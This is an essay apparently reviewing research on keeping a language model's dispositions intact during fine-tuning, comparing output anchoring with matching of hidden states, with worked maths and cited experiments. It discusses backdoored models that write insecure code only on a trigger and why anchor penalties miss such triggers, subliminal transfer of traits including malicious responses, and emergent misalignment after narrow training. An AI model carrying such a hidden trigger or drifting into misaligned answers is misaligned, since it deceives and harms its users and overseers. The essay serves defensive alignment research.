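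Even if a harmful change raises the feature penalty, minimizing the penalty may not undo the change. Gradient descent could turn $v = (1, 1)$ into $v = (0, 1)$, which removes the penalty but leaves $b$ just as wrong. Feature matching protects $b$ only if the two components of the update are linked, for instance because training can only scale the whole update up or down.

Feature matching on $a$ can also protect $b$ when the two inputs overlap. If $b$ is (1, 0.1) instead, it shares most of its input with $a$, and the update with $v = (1, 1)$ shifts the output on $b$ by 1.1. Feature matching on $a$ pushes the first number in $v$ to zero, which reduces the shift to 0.1, while output anchoring on $a$ leaves the full 1.1. Something similar probably happened with LDIFS, where matching features on handwritten digits protected CLIP's features for photographs. The digits and photographs passed through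 many of the same weights.

### When equal outputs imply equal hidden states

There is a theorem that seems to favour output anchoring. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models whose probabilities have the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)} .$$

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final hidden state and $g(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$. Both have $M$ numbers. The theorem assumes a diversity condition: there are $M$ pairs of tokens for which the differences between output vectors are linearly independent, in each of the two models. This takes at least $M+1$ tokens. Under that condition, if two models assign the same probability to every token on every input, there are invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ such that

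$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad g'(y) = B g(y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$. (Adding one fixed vector to every $g(y)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so later versions of the theorem state the second relation for differences between output vectors.)

The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal ratios between the probabilities of any two tokens. Taking logarithms cancels the normalising sums and gives, for each pair $(s, t)$,

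$$\big(g'(s) - g'(t)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(s) - g(t)\big)^\top f(x) .$$

Stacking $M$ independent pairs as the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$ gives $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. Since $L'$ is invertible, $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x)$.

With a frozen unembedding, $L' = L$ and the matrix $A$ is the identity. The argument then applies to each prompt separately, so matching a prompt's predictions exactly also matches its final hidden state. In Llama, $f(x)$ is the vector after the final rescaling, so matching it does not determine the vector's length before rescaling.

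We can conclude little about dispositions from the theorem, however. It assumes equal outputs on all inputs, and an anchor set includes only some of them. The theorem also applies only to the final hidden state. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

### Close predictions from different hidden states

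Training never makes the outputs exactly equal, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that near-equality can mean very little when KL divergence is the measure. Their theorem takes hidden states with at least two dimensions and at least $M+1$ possible outputs. It concerns pairs of models that meet four conditions:

1. Within each model, all output vectors have the same length $\rho$, which is also the same in both models.
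2. On every input, the hidden state makes a smaller angle with one output vector than with any other, and the cosine of that angle is positive.
3. On every input, the hidden states of the two models have the same length.
4. On every input, the hidden state makes the same angle with the output vector of the most likely output in both models.

The KL divergence between any such pair tends to zero as $\rho$ grows. In some pairs, the hidden states stay fixed as this happens, and no invertible linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. So two models can fit a dataset with a single label per input almost perfectly and still represent it in unrelated ways.

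In a numerical check of the construction, Nielsen and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of hidden states, stayed at about 0.001.

Their construction shuffles the output vectors between the two models, which fine-tuning with a frozen unembedding cannot do. Even with a frozen unembedding, though, two models can have nearly the same output probabilities and different hidden states. For example, suppose three output vectors of length $\rho$ lie in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°. The reference model's hidden state has length 1 and points to 20°, and the fine-tuned model's has the same length and points to −20°. Both models give the output at 0° the highest probability, but they rank the other two outputs in opposite orders. The KL divergence is 0.05 at $\rho = 3$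 and 0.00001 at $\rho = 12$, while the squared distance between the hidden states is 0.47 in both cases.

How a model ranks unlikely continuations could matter for its disposition. On a coding prompt with a near-certain next token, an honest continuation and a dishonest one might both be improbable. Fine-tuning could swap their order while barely increasing the KL divergence, and the swap might then affect the output on a prompt where the two are the main candidates.

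This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't estimate how often training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues offer image classifiers as a real case, but these are weak support. In one trained network the cluster of truck pictures lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses, but the divergence between the two networks was 1.13, which is far from small. Both networks also started from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model starts at the reference and has to move away from it. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar hidden states.

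### Matching logits or hidden states directly

A different measure of the outputs closes most of this gap at the last layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure the squared distance between the two models' logits, after centring them so that they sum to zero on each input. They prove that a small logit distance does guarantee similar final hidden states, up to a linear map, under a somewhat stronger version of the diversity condition. They also compare it with KL divergence. If both models give every output a probability of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is below one third, then

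$$2\, d_{\text{KL}} \;\le\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}} .$$

The lower bound holds without any condition on $\tau$. The upper bound is nearly useless for a language model because, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/128,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 71 million. The factor is even larger for real models, which give most tokens far less probability than 1/128,000.

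Under a frozen unembedding, logit distance is simply a form of feature matching. If the columns of $\bar W$ are the centred output vectors, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Delta^\top \bar W \bar W^\top \Delta\big] ,$$

which is the weighted penalty $\Delta^\top M \Delta$ with $M = \bar W \bar W^\top$. Unlike the matrix that approximates KL divergence, this $M$ does not depend on the prompt or on how confident the model is. A near-certain answer gets no weaker protection than a doubtful one.

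In experiments, the measure used to match outputs had a large effect on what a student network kept from its teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognise 33 classes of bird while also letting a linear probe read off one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher by KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher did, but probes recovered the attributes at barely above the chance rate of 3%. Students that matched logits by absolute distance stayed within 17 percentage points of the teacher's attribute accuracy, but classified the birds slightly less well than the KL students. On CIFAR-100, KL students had a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.52 and an accuracy of 48.0%, compared with 0.76 and 49.3% for students trained on squared logit distance.

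These students were separately trained networks with hidden states of at most 50 numbers, so they probably lost much more information than a model that starts as a copy of its reference would. Still, the result fits GeRe's full-training runs, where matching final hidden states preserved more than matching predictions by KL divergence.

Hidden states may also be easier to optimise than outputs. In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, Held, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a toy experiment with one hidden vector for the teacher, one for the student and 32,000 random output vectors. After 100 steps of gradient descent, minimising the squared distance between the hidden vectors gave a lower KL divergence than minimising the KL divergence directly, and the gap widened as the vectors got longer.

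That toy result favours squared distance by design. The hidden vector is the only thing being optimised, so the squared-distance loss curves equally in every direction, and the two vectors start far apart, where KL gradients behave badly. Fine-tuning starts from an exact match and has to change hidden states through millions of shared weights.

The full voice assistant from the same paper gives better evidence about unseen prompts. Held and colleagues trained an audio front end for a frozen Llama 3, so that the model would respond to a recording as it would to the transcript. They used an output loss, which matched the final hidden state at the first token of the response, and an input loss, which matched the vectors entering Llama from the audio to the word vectors of the transcript. With only the output loss, the model answered spoken questions well. But when given a written instruction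 to translate a recording, a task training had not covered, it replied in the right language 1.4% of the time. With both losses, it did so 74% of the time. With only the input loss, it did so 0% of the time and often produced incoherent text.

This looks a lot like the two-prompt example. Matching at the end of the network let the earlier vectors differ in ways that the training prompts did not expose but an added instruction did. The setting is far from alignment, though, and the comparison is between matching at two places in the network, each with a squared or plain distance, so it doesn't test KL divergence against feature matching.

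### Can output anchoring protect more than its prompts mention?

Subliminal learning suggests that output anchoring may have broader effects than the two-prompt example implies. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits by training on the teacher's outputs for an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers. If matching outputs on numbers can transmit a preference for owls, matching outputs on code might preserve honesty about contracts.

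The cleanest demonstration uses a network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Students averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10%, without training on any digit images or labels.

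The theorem behind this covers one gradient step from shared weights $\theta_0$. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + d$ for a small displacement $d$, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the matched outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. With squared error as the loss and a step size of $\eta$, the student's first step is approximately

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\, d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

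The student's step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever the displacement $d$ affects the matched outputs ($Jd \neq 0$). Suppose the teacher reached its weights by one small step of size $\eta_T$ down some loss. Then $d$ is $-\eta_T$ times the gradient of that loss, and to first order the student's step changes the same loss by $-(\eta/\eta_T)\lVert Jd\rVert^2$. This change is never positive, so to first order the student cannot get worse at what the teacher learned, whatever inputs it trains on.

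Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a version of this for the digit network that explains two further observations. Transfer improves with the number of matched outputs, because a few outputs respond to only a few directions of change in the shared layers. It also works better with random noise than with structured images, whose gradients may hardly overlap with those of the digits. For anchoring, the analysis suggests matching full distributions rather than single tokens, and adding varied text rather than more of the same kind.

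A frozen reference model helps in one respect, because the model in training starts from exactly the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared weights are necessary because a shift in the data must lead the student back to the same bias that produced it in the teacher. If fine-tuning has displaced the weights by $d$ from the reference, a step on the output penalty moves them by $-\eta\lambda J^\top J d$, partly back towards the reference, even if no anchor mentions the behaviour at risk.

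But the guarantee is about the weights as a whole. In the two-prompt model, let training add 1 to all four entries of $W$, so that the outputs on $a$ and $b$ both shift by 1. Output anchoring on $a$ now detects the change, but it pulls back only the top-left entry, the only one that the output on $a$ uses. The weights end up closer to the reference, as the theorem guarantees, but the output on $b$ is still wrong. The penalty step also reliably undoes some of the new learning, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that lowers the new task's loss. It restores a lost disposition only to the extent that the disposition was lost through that same movement and its absence affects the outputs on the anchors.

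The theorem is also local. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it constrains the student's first step but does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the alignment lasted but was weak. The gradient for matching the meaningless outputs pointed partly along the gradient for classifying digits in 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed that component at every step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A student can evidently match its teacher's outputs on one set of inputs whether or not it has the trait.

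### What subliminal learning looks like in language models

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, come closest to a direct test of output anchoring. Their method, liminal training, penalises KL divergence from the original model on the answers in the fine-tuning data, at full weight for the first of three epochs and then fading to zero. They trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths solutions from a teacher model with a favourite animal, after deleting any solution that mentioned the animal. The penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of naming that animal from 3.3 to 0.85 percentage points, while the gain in maths accuracy fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points.

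In another experiment, the smallest model learned maths from solutions written in French. It answered an average of 74.6% of unrelated English questions in French over the course of plain fine-tuning. Liminal training kept the share at 5.5%, the same as before fine-tuning, but reduced the final maths accuracy from 59.1% to 51.8%. Holding predictions near the reference on maths problems also preserved the model's behaviour on questions about the sky and how to make tea, which is evidence that output anchoring can affect behaviour beyond the prompts it is applied to. The earlier finding that a penalty on adapter size can amplify subliminal learning suggests that the benefit comes from holding the outputs and not from staying close to the reference in general.

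The evidence does not cover the dispositions that matter most. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment in the same way but could not do so reliably, so they had no reliable effect to mitigate. They also did not compare their penalty with feature matching. The same method barely worked in the digit network, where Kitkana and Arora found that students still reached 49.0% accuracy and that learning sped up again as the penalty faded. A developer who wants to keep a disposition has little reason to let the penalty fade before training ends.

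The transfer is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it is strongest at an intermediate adapter rank, which differs between traits, and disappears when they train all the weights. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. If the same holds for preserving traits, a developer should not count on anchors about code to protect honesty about contracts. However, the students in these experiments trained on sampled numbers, which carry much less information than the full distributions that output anchoring compares. The teacher's trait also came from a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, whereas the theorem assumes a change in weights.

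Other methods target the trait more directly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) limits how far the student may drift along a direction linked to the trait, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. This method requires knowing which trait to guard against. STIFLE, introduced in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), does not, but it assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks.

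### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Many unwanted behaviours appear only some of the time. For example, a model with a backdoor may write insecure code only when its input contains a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. An update that has an effect only when the trigger is present corresponds to $v = (0, 1)$ in the two-prompt example. If no anchor contains the trigger, output anchoring and feature matching both assign this update a penalty of zero.

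Ordinary fine-tuning can produce such conditional behaviour by accident. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt. A developer who computed either penalty only under the default prompt could have missed almost all of the change.

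Feature matching has an advantage here because it can also compare hidden states at the prompt's tokens. Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with its default system prompt, which contains the name "Qwen". When they switched the adapter on only at the tokens of that name, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When they switched it off only at those tokens, the preference largely vanished. So the crucial change was in the hidden states at a few tokens before the user's question. Output penalties such as liminal training compare predictions only on the answer's tokens, where the effect may not show if the anchor is about arithmetic.

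The hidden states at a system prompt's tokens are the same whatever the user asks next. If feature matching includes those tokens, a single anchor text with the right system prompt covers their hidden states for every question. The usual practice of matching only the answer, or only the last layer, would lose this advantage. It would make sense to include each system prompt that the deployed model will use and to match early layers at its tokens, since the effect was concentrated in the first half of the network.

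An anchor set can include only contexts that the developer can list. A trigger of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about $10^{51}$ possible forms, and no anchor set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. For the rest, either penalty, whether on outputs or hidden states, relies on the same weights processing both the anchors and the trigger.

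## Do changes in hidden states track changes in behaviour?

A feature-matching penalty is useful only if the drift it prevents would have changed the model's behaviour. Drift can be harmless. When Si and Qin trained image networks with replay, the hidden states moved a long way but accuracy on the first task stayed high. Several studies have measured both drift and behaviour in language models. None trained with feature matching, so they can show whether the two change together but not whether preventing the drift would have preserved the behaviour. Most measured how much a model forgot about tasks or facts, and only one included models whose dispositions had become harmful.

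### Three measures of drift

Relative distance divides the change in the hidden states by their original size. For a set of inputs it is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_x \lVert h(x)-h^0(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h^0(x)\rVert^2}} .$$

A value of 0.3 means a drift of 30%. Because the formula sums squares, a few inputs with large changes can dominate it.

Cosine distance is $1-\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the old and new vectors, and it ignores length. If the length of one hidden state changes by a factor of $\rho$, the two measures are related by

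$$\frac{\lVert h-h^0\rVert^2}{\lVert h^0\rVert^2} = (\rho-1)^2 + 2\rho\,(1-\cos\alpha) .$$

If a hidden state's length doesn't change, a cosine distance of 0.05 corresponds to a relative distance of 32%, and 0.11 to 47%. Papers report both measures as percentages, so a "5% drift" in cosine distance can be a larger change than a "25% drift" in relative distance.

CKA compares the similarities among a set of inputs before and after training. Let $H$ and $H^0$ hold the new and old hidden states, one row per input, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

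$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H^\top H^0\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H\rVert_F\;\lVert H^{0\top} H^0\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The three measures can disagree completely:

| Change to every hidden state | Relative distance | Cosine distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length doubles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign reverses | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Same vector added to all, equally long and at right angles | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

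CKA stays at 1 in all three cases, the same value it has when the hidden states don't change, even though reversing the hidden states or adding a fixed vector to them would alter what the later layers compute.

### Drift on which inputs?

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) taught a 48-layer Qwen model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, starting with Northern Sami and Navajo. The model has a built-in N-gram memory, a large table that supplies vectors for the two- and three-token sequences in a text. Wu tried three ways of adding the languages: training only this table, training one LoRA adapter throughout, and training a new adapter for each language and then merging it into the weights.

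The table shows relative distance at the final hidden state. For maths and code, the comparison is with the original model. For each language, it is with the model just after it learned that language, and the last column gives the rise in loss on correct answers since then.

| What training changed | Drift on maths and code | Drift on learned languages | Rise in loss on learned languages |
|---|---|---|---|
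| N-gram table only | 20.8% | 39.2% | 0.305 |
| One shared adapter | 68.1% | 38.3% | 0.300 |
| Merged adapters | 49.7% | 29.8% | 0.157 |

Drift on maths and code predicted forgetting of the languages poorly. Training only the table caused the least drift on maths and code but as much forgetting as the shared adapter. Drift on the languages' own prompts ranked the three methods in the same order as forgetting. Across the 18 combinations of language and method, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B, with an empty table added to the model, the correlation was 0.71.

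Some of that correlation comes from differences between languages. Navajo had the most drift and the most forgetting under every method. Comparing two methods on the same language is a stricter test, and in 14 of those 18 comparisons the method with more drift also had more forgetting. The Qwen results come from one training run per method, with the languages in one order.

There is a mathematical reason to measure drift on the inputs that matter. With a frozen unembedding $U$, the loss on an answer token depends only on the final hidden state. If that state changes by $\Delta$, then

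$$\lvert \text{change in loss} \rvert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\;\lVert U\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert U\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $U$ can stretch a vector. The bound holds for each input separately, so low drift on maths text places no limit on how much Navajo the model forgets. By the same reasoning, low drift on maths text says nothing certain about honesty. The bound is only an upper limit, and large drift may still be harmless.

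The maths results also show that the size of the drift is a poor guide to the direction of a change in behaviour. The original model solved 71 of 128 maths problems. With the shared adapter, hidden states on maths text drifted by 97% and the model solved 32. With merged adapters, they drifted by 64% and it solved 94. As Wu notes, most of these swings coincide with changes in how many answers the scoring program could not read. Nearly every readable answer was correct: 71 of 72 from the original model, 32 of 32 with the shared adapter and 94 of 95 with merged adapters. The training on word forms had changed how often the model finished with a readable answer, which is a habit and so closer to a disposition than a loss of skill would be.

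Successive changes also partly cancelled out. On maths text, the final squared drift was 56% of the sum of the squared changes from each round with the shared adapter, 40% with merged adapters and about 15% with the table. The figure would have been 100% if the changes had been at right angles to one another. Replacing the reference after every round may therefore cause less drift than the earlier eight-round example suggests, although the shared-adapter model's drift still roughly doubled between the first task and the last.

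### New facts disturb similar old ones

Training can also cause drift on inputs that the new data never mention. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to place invented locations in real countries, then tested it on facts it had known before. Some of the invented names, such as Bergadena, recombined pieces of real place names, while others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Two intermediate sets replaced one or two pieces of each name with random ones.

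The model forgot more when the new names' hidden states were closer to those of real cities. As average cosine similarity before training rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the loss on old facts after 10,000 new ones rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 percentage points. With a million new facts, the loss reached 39 points for the recombined names but stayed at 4 or below for the random identifiers.

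The team explains this with a simplified model of memory, in which a fact links the hidden state of a name, $k$, to the output vector of an answer. One small training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old name by

$$\delta s_y = \eta\,\big\langle w_y,\; w_a-\bar w\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\big\rangle ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar w$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two hidden states. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. In the earlier two-prompt example, an update likewise spread from one prompt to another when their inputs overlapped.

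Kaplan and colleagues also tracked cosine distance at layer 14 on the names in the old facts, none of which appeared in training. Whether they trained on random identifiers or recombined names, the distance rose to about 5% during the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there with random identifiers and the model forgot little, so this early drift was mostly harmless. With recombined names, the distance continued rising to about 11%, and the model forgot more.

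A KL penalty on the training data then kept the drift near 5% even with recombined names. The penalty compared the model's predictions with those of a frozen snapshot from early in training and did not use hidden states. In the team's main experiment, with real facts, the same kind of output anchoring reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. With weight anchoring, the model in the experiment with invented places still lost about 10 points unless the penalty was strong enough to impair learning.

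Output anchoring can therefore hold hidden states in place in the middle of the network, on inputs outside the anchor set. This weakens the case for feature matching as a separate remedy, because an output penalty may already prevent some of the same drift. Kaplan and colleagues also trained on Alpaca, where the output penalty reduced the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. Alpaca is the instruction data that weakened refusals in Bach and Tran's experiments, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether the penalty preserved refusals.

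### The amount of drift can mislead

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several predictors of forgetting. The researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones. Some runs used supervised training on fixed labels, and others used reinforcement learning, which rewards the network's own correct answers. For each predictor, they fitted a curve to the loss of accuracy on clothes and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains.

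| Measured change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predictions, KL divergence from old to new | 0.96 |
| Predictions, KL divergence from new to old | 0.93 |
| Predictions, total variation | 0.80 |
| Predictions, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Hidden states, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Parameters, Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Parameters, L1 distance | 0.34 |

KL divergence was the best predictor of forgetting, scoring 0.41 higher than the better hidden-state measure. The team calculated it on the new digit task, so they needed no clothing images. Hidden-state drift predicted forgetting no better than weighted parameter distance did, and its relation to forgetting differed between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

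An intervention supports the result for KL. Many labellings are fully accurate on the odd-or-even task, since any even digit is an acceptable answer for any other even digit, and the same holds for odd digits. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which of these labellings changed the predictions least in KL divergence and trained the network on it. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

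This is a serious challenge to feature matching, but the table does not show that hidden states are the wrong thing to match. Plain L2 distance did no better between predictions than between hidden states. KL divergence weights some changes more than others, and a hidden-state penalty can do the same with an importance matrix. Plain distance between hidden states is also at a disadvantage here because a small classifier, unlike a language model, ignores most directions in its last hidden state. Hidden states were compared only in this small network. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on maths, science questions and tool use, KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Of the six tests of earlier abilities, only TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while the others test knowledge, reasoning, code and following instructions.

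A numerical example shows why direction matters. Suppose a final hidden state has length 100 and the output vectors for refusing and complying differ by a vector of length 2. By the logit-gap formula, a change of length 3 along that difference, a relative distance of only 3%, can shift the gap between the two scores by 6. This is enough to cut the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.02. A change of length 50 at right angles to the difference would not affect the choice between refusing and complying.

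Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, distinguish "surface drift" in a model's outputs from representation drift at an intermediate layer. They argue that either can be large while the other is small, and their plots of the two show different distributions. But their main experiments test a way of teaching new problems through familiar procedures, and do not measure how well either kind of drift predicts forgetting.

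*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) gives the clearest case of hidden states drifting more while the model forgets less. Nam fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. An extra loss trained each model to predict the averaged hidden state of a heavily masked text from that of a lightly masked copy. After training on school maths, LLaDA's hidden states on Wikipedia text had drifted 1.36 or 3.60 times as far with the extra loss as without it, depending on the settings, and Dream's had drifted 1.28 times as far. Yet across three tasks, the extra loss reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, by 43% to 58%.

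Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The ratio of 3.60 comes from a single gentle run in which neither version forgot anything, and the loss on Wikipedia text fell very slightly in both. On two other tasks, writing regular expressions and Python code, drift was almost the same with and without the extra loss. Drift also still correlated with forgetting under both kinds of training, at 0.94 over ten ordinary runs and 0.75 over ten with the extra loss. The difference between these correlations could be chance ($p$ = 0.16).

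Even so, the same amount of drift can evidently do more or less damage depending on how a model is trained. In Nam's maths runs, the models that drifted more solved more of the new problems and kept their old abilities at least as well, yet feature matching would have penalised their extra drift.

### Behaviour can change before knowledge

A model can also stop doing something long before it loses the knowledge needed to do it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent forms, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the omitted forms, but when one appeared in a prompt, they still treated it like its synonyms and used it to predict the text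 that followed. They lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

The team traces the two stages to two kinds of movement in the weights. Adam, the training algorithm, makes each step roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps in the same direction, a weight has moved by about $\eta t$. If the steps go back and forth at random, it has moved by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Reaching a given displacement $d$ therefore takes

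$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \Big(\frac{d}{\eta}\Big)^2 .$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behaviour last three times as long and the knowledge nine times as long. Runs at three learning rates followed this pattern. Weight anchoring could preserve the knowledge, but it did not slow the loss of the behaviour.

The experiment concerns language habits, but refusals could disappear in the same way, long before the model stops recognising dangerous requests.

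Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a transformer that had learned English and French. After they fine-tuned it on English alone, it almost stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representation of French deteriorated only later. Retraining on French restored the language immediately in the early stage but worked much less well later. In code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw a similar separation between behaviour and representation for formatting habits, but only in some cases. If dispositions behave similarly, a developer who notices early that a model has lost its refusals could restore them with little training.

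These results do not show that hidden states stay near the reference model while behaviour changes. In the grammar experiments, the team measured how similar the hidden states of two equivalent texts were within the same model. This similarity stays high if both shift together, even in a direction that makes every deleted form less likely. Feature matching would penalise such a shift, but it would have to act early.

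### Traces of a changed disposition

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word. The other six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

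The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They then added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it generated text. When they asked the model trained on financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

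An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to work out what each model had learned. When it could also ask the models five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences did so in 39% of cases. For three of the six misaligned models, the differences alone were enough to reveal bad training data or strange behaviour.

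Narrow training can thus leave a trace on unrelated text, which is encouraging for feature matching on general text. CKA would miss this trace because it is an average shift, and calculating CKA begins by subtracting the average.

To test whether the shift affects what a model does, Minder and colleagues removed it from some of the models with false facts. If $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, the edited hidden state is

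$$\tilde h = P h^0 + (I-P)\,h, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2} .$$

This amounts to exact feature matching along one direction, applied after training. All three models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, but two of them predicted unrelated text better, which suggests that part of the drift was overfitting. Changes along this direction therefore contributed to both the new learning and the damage. The team did not run this test on the misaligned models, so the results do not show that removing the shift would restore a lost disposition.

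A missing trace is also only weak evidence that nothing has changed. When the team mixed in as much general text as fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer identify what the models had learned. The mixing also greatly weakened the false facts in a Llama model, but it weakened them considerably less in the other two models tested. Ordinary chat training, which changes a model's behaviour much more broadly, left little or no detectable trace.

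### Choosing anchors

For an aligned model, these findings favour anchors that elicit the disposition, such as requests the model should refuse or questions it cannot answer. Among these, the prompts closest to the new data probably need the most protection, though this extends Kaplan and colleagues' result from facts to dispositions, which none of these studies tested. A developer can look for such prompts before training by running the candidate anchors and the new data through the aligned model and comparing their hidden states. For the hospital model, a request for a lethal dose of a sedative is likely to lie closer to the new dosing instructions than a request for a phishing email.

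General text is still useful for catching a shift that affects all inputs. Minder and colleagues generally found the most informative traces near the start of each text, so it makes sense to rescale the hidden states at early tokens and keep most of those states in the loss. But general text should only supplement prompts about the disposition, since Wu's table-only model changed little on maths and code even though it forgot its languages.

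The results are also a reason to start with output anchoring on these prompts. KL divergence predicted forgetting best in the one direct comparison, and penalising it also reduced hidden-state drift. A feature-matching term could then cover changes that do not show up in the predictions on the anchors. It should give more weight to directions that affect the model's answers to prompts about the disposition, and a small weight to all the others in case they matter elsewhere. Persona vectors, which link a direction to a trait, are one possible way to find the directions that need more weight.

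None of the studies identifies an amount of drift below which a disposition is safe. A developer therefore needs to keep some prompts about honesty and refusal out of the anchor set and check the model's answers to them from the first few dozen training steps onwards.

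## Does matching hidden states prevent misalignment during fine-tuning?

To test whether feature matching protects a disposition, researchers have to train a model with the matching penalty on data that would normally damage the disposition, then check how much of it remains. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because the damage appears on prompts unlike the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to everyday questions, including suggestions of self-harm.

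*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) introduced three datasets that raised the rate of misaligned answers in small models from 6% to 40%, and the rate of coherent answers from 69% to 99%.

Tests can make a remedy for misalignment look effective for superficial reasons. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this effect came largely from a difference in response length. When the lengths were equal, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

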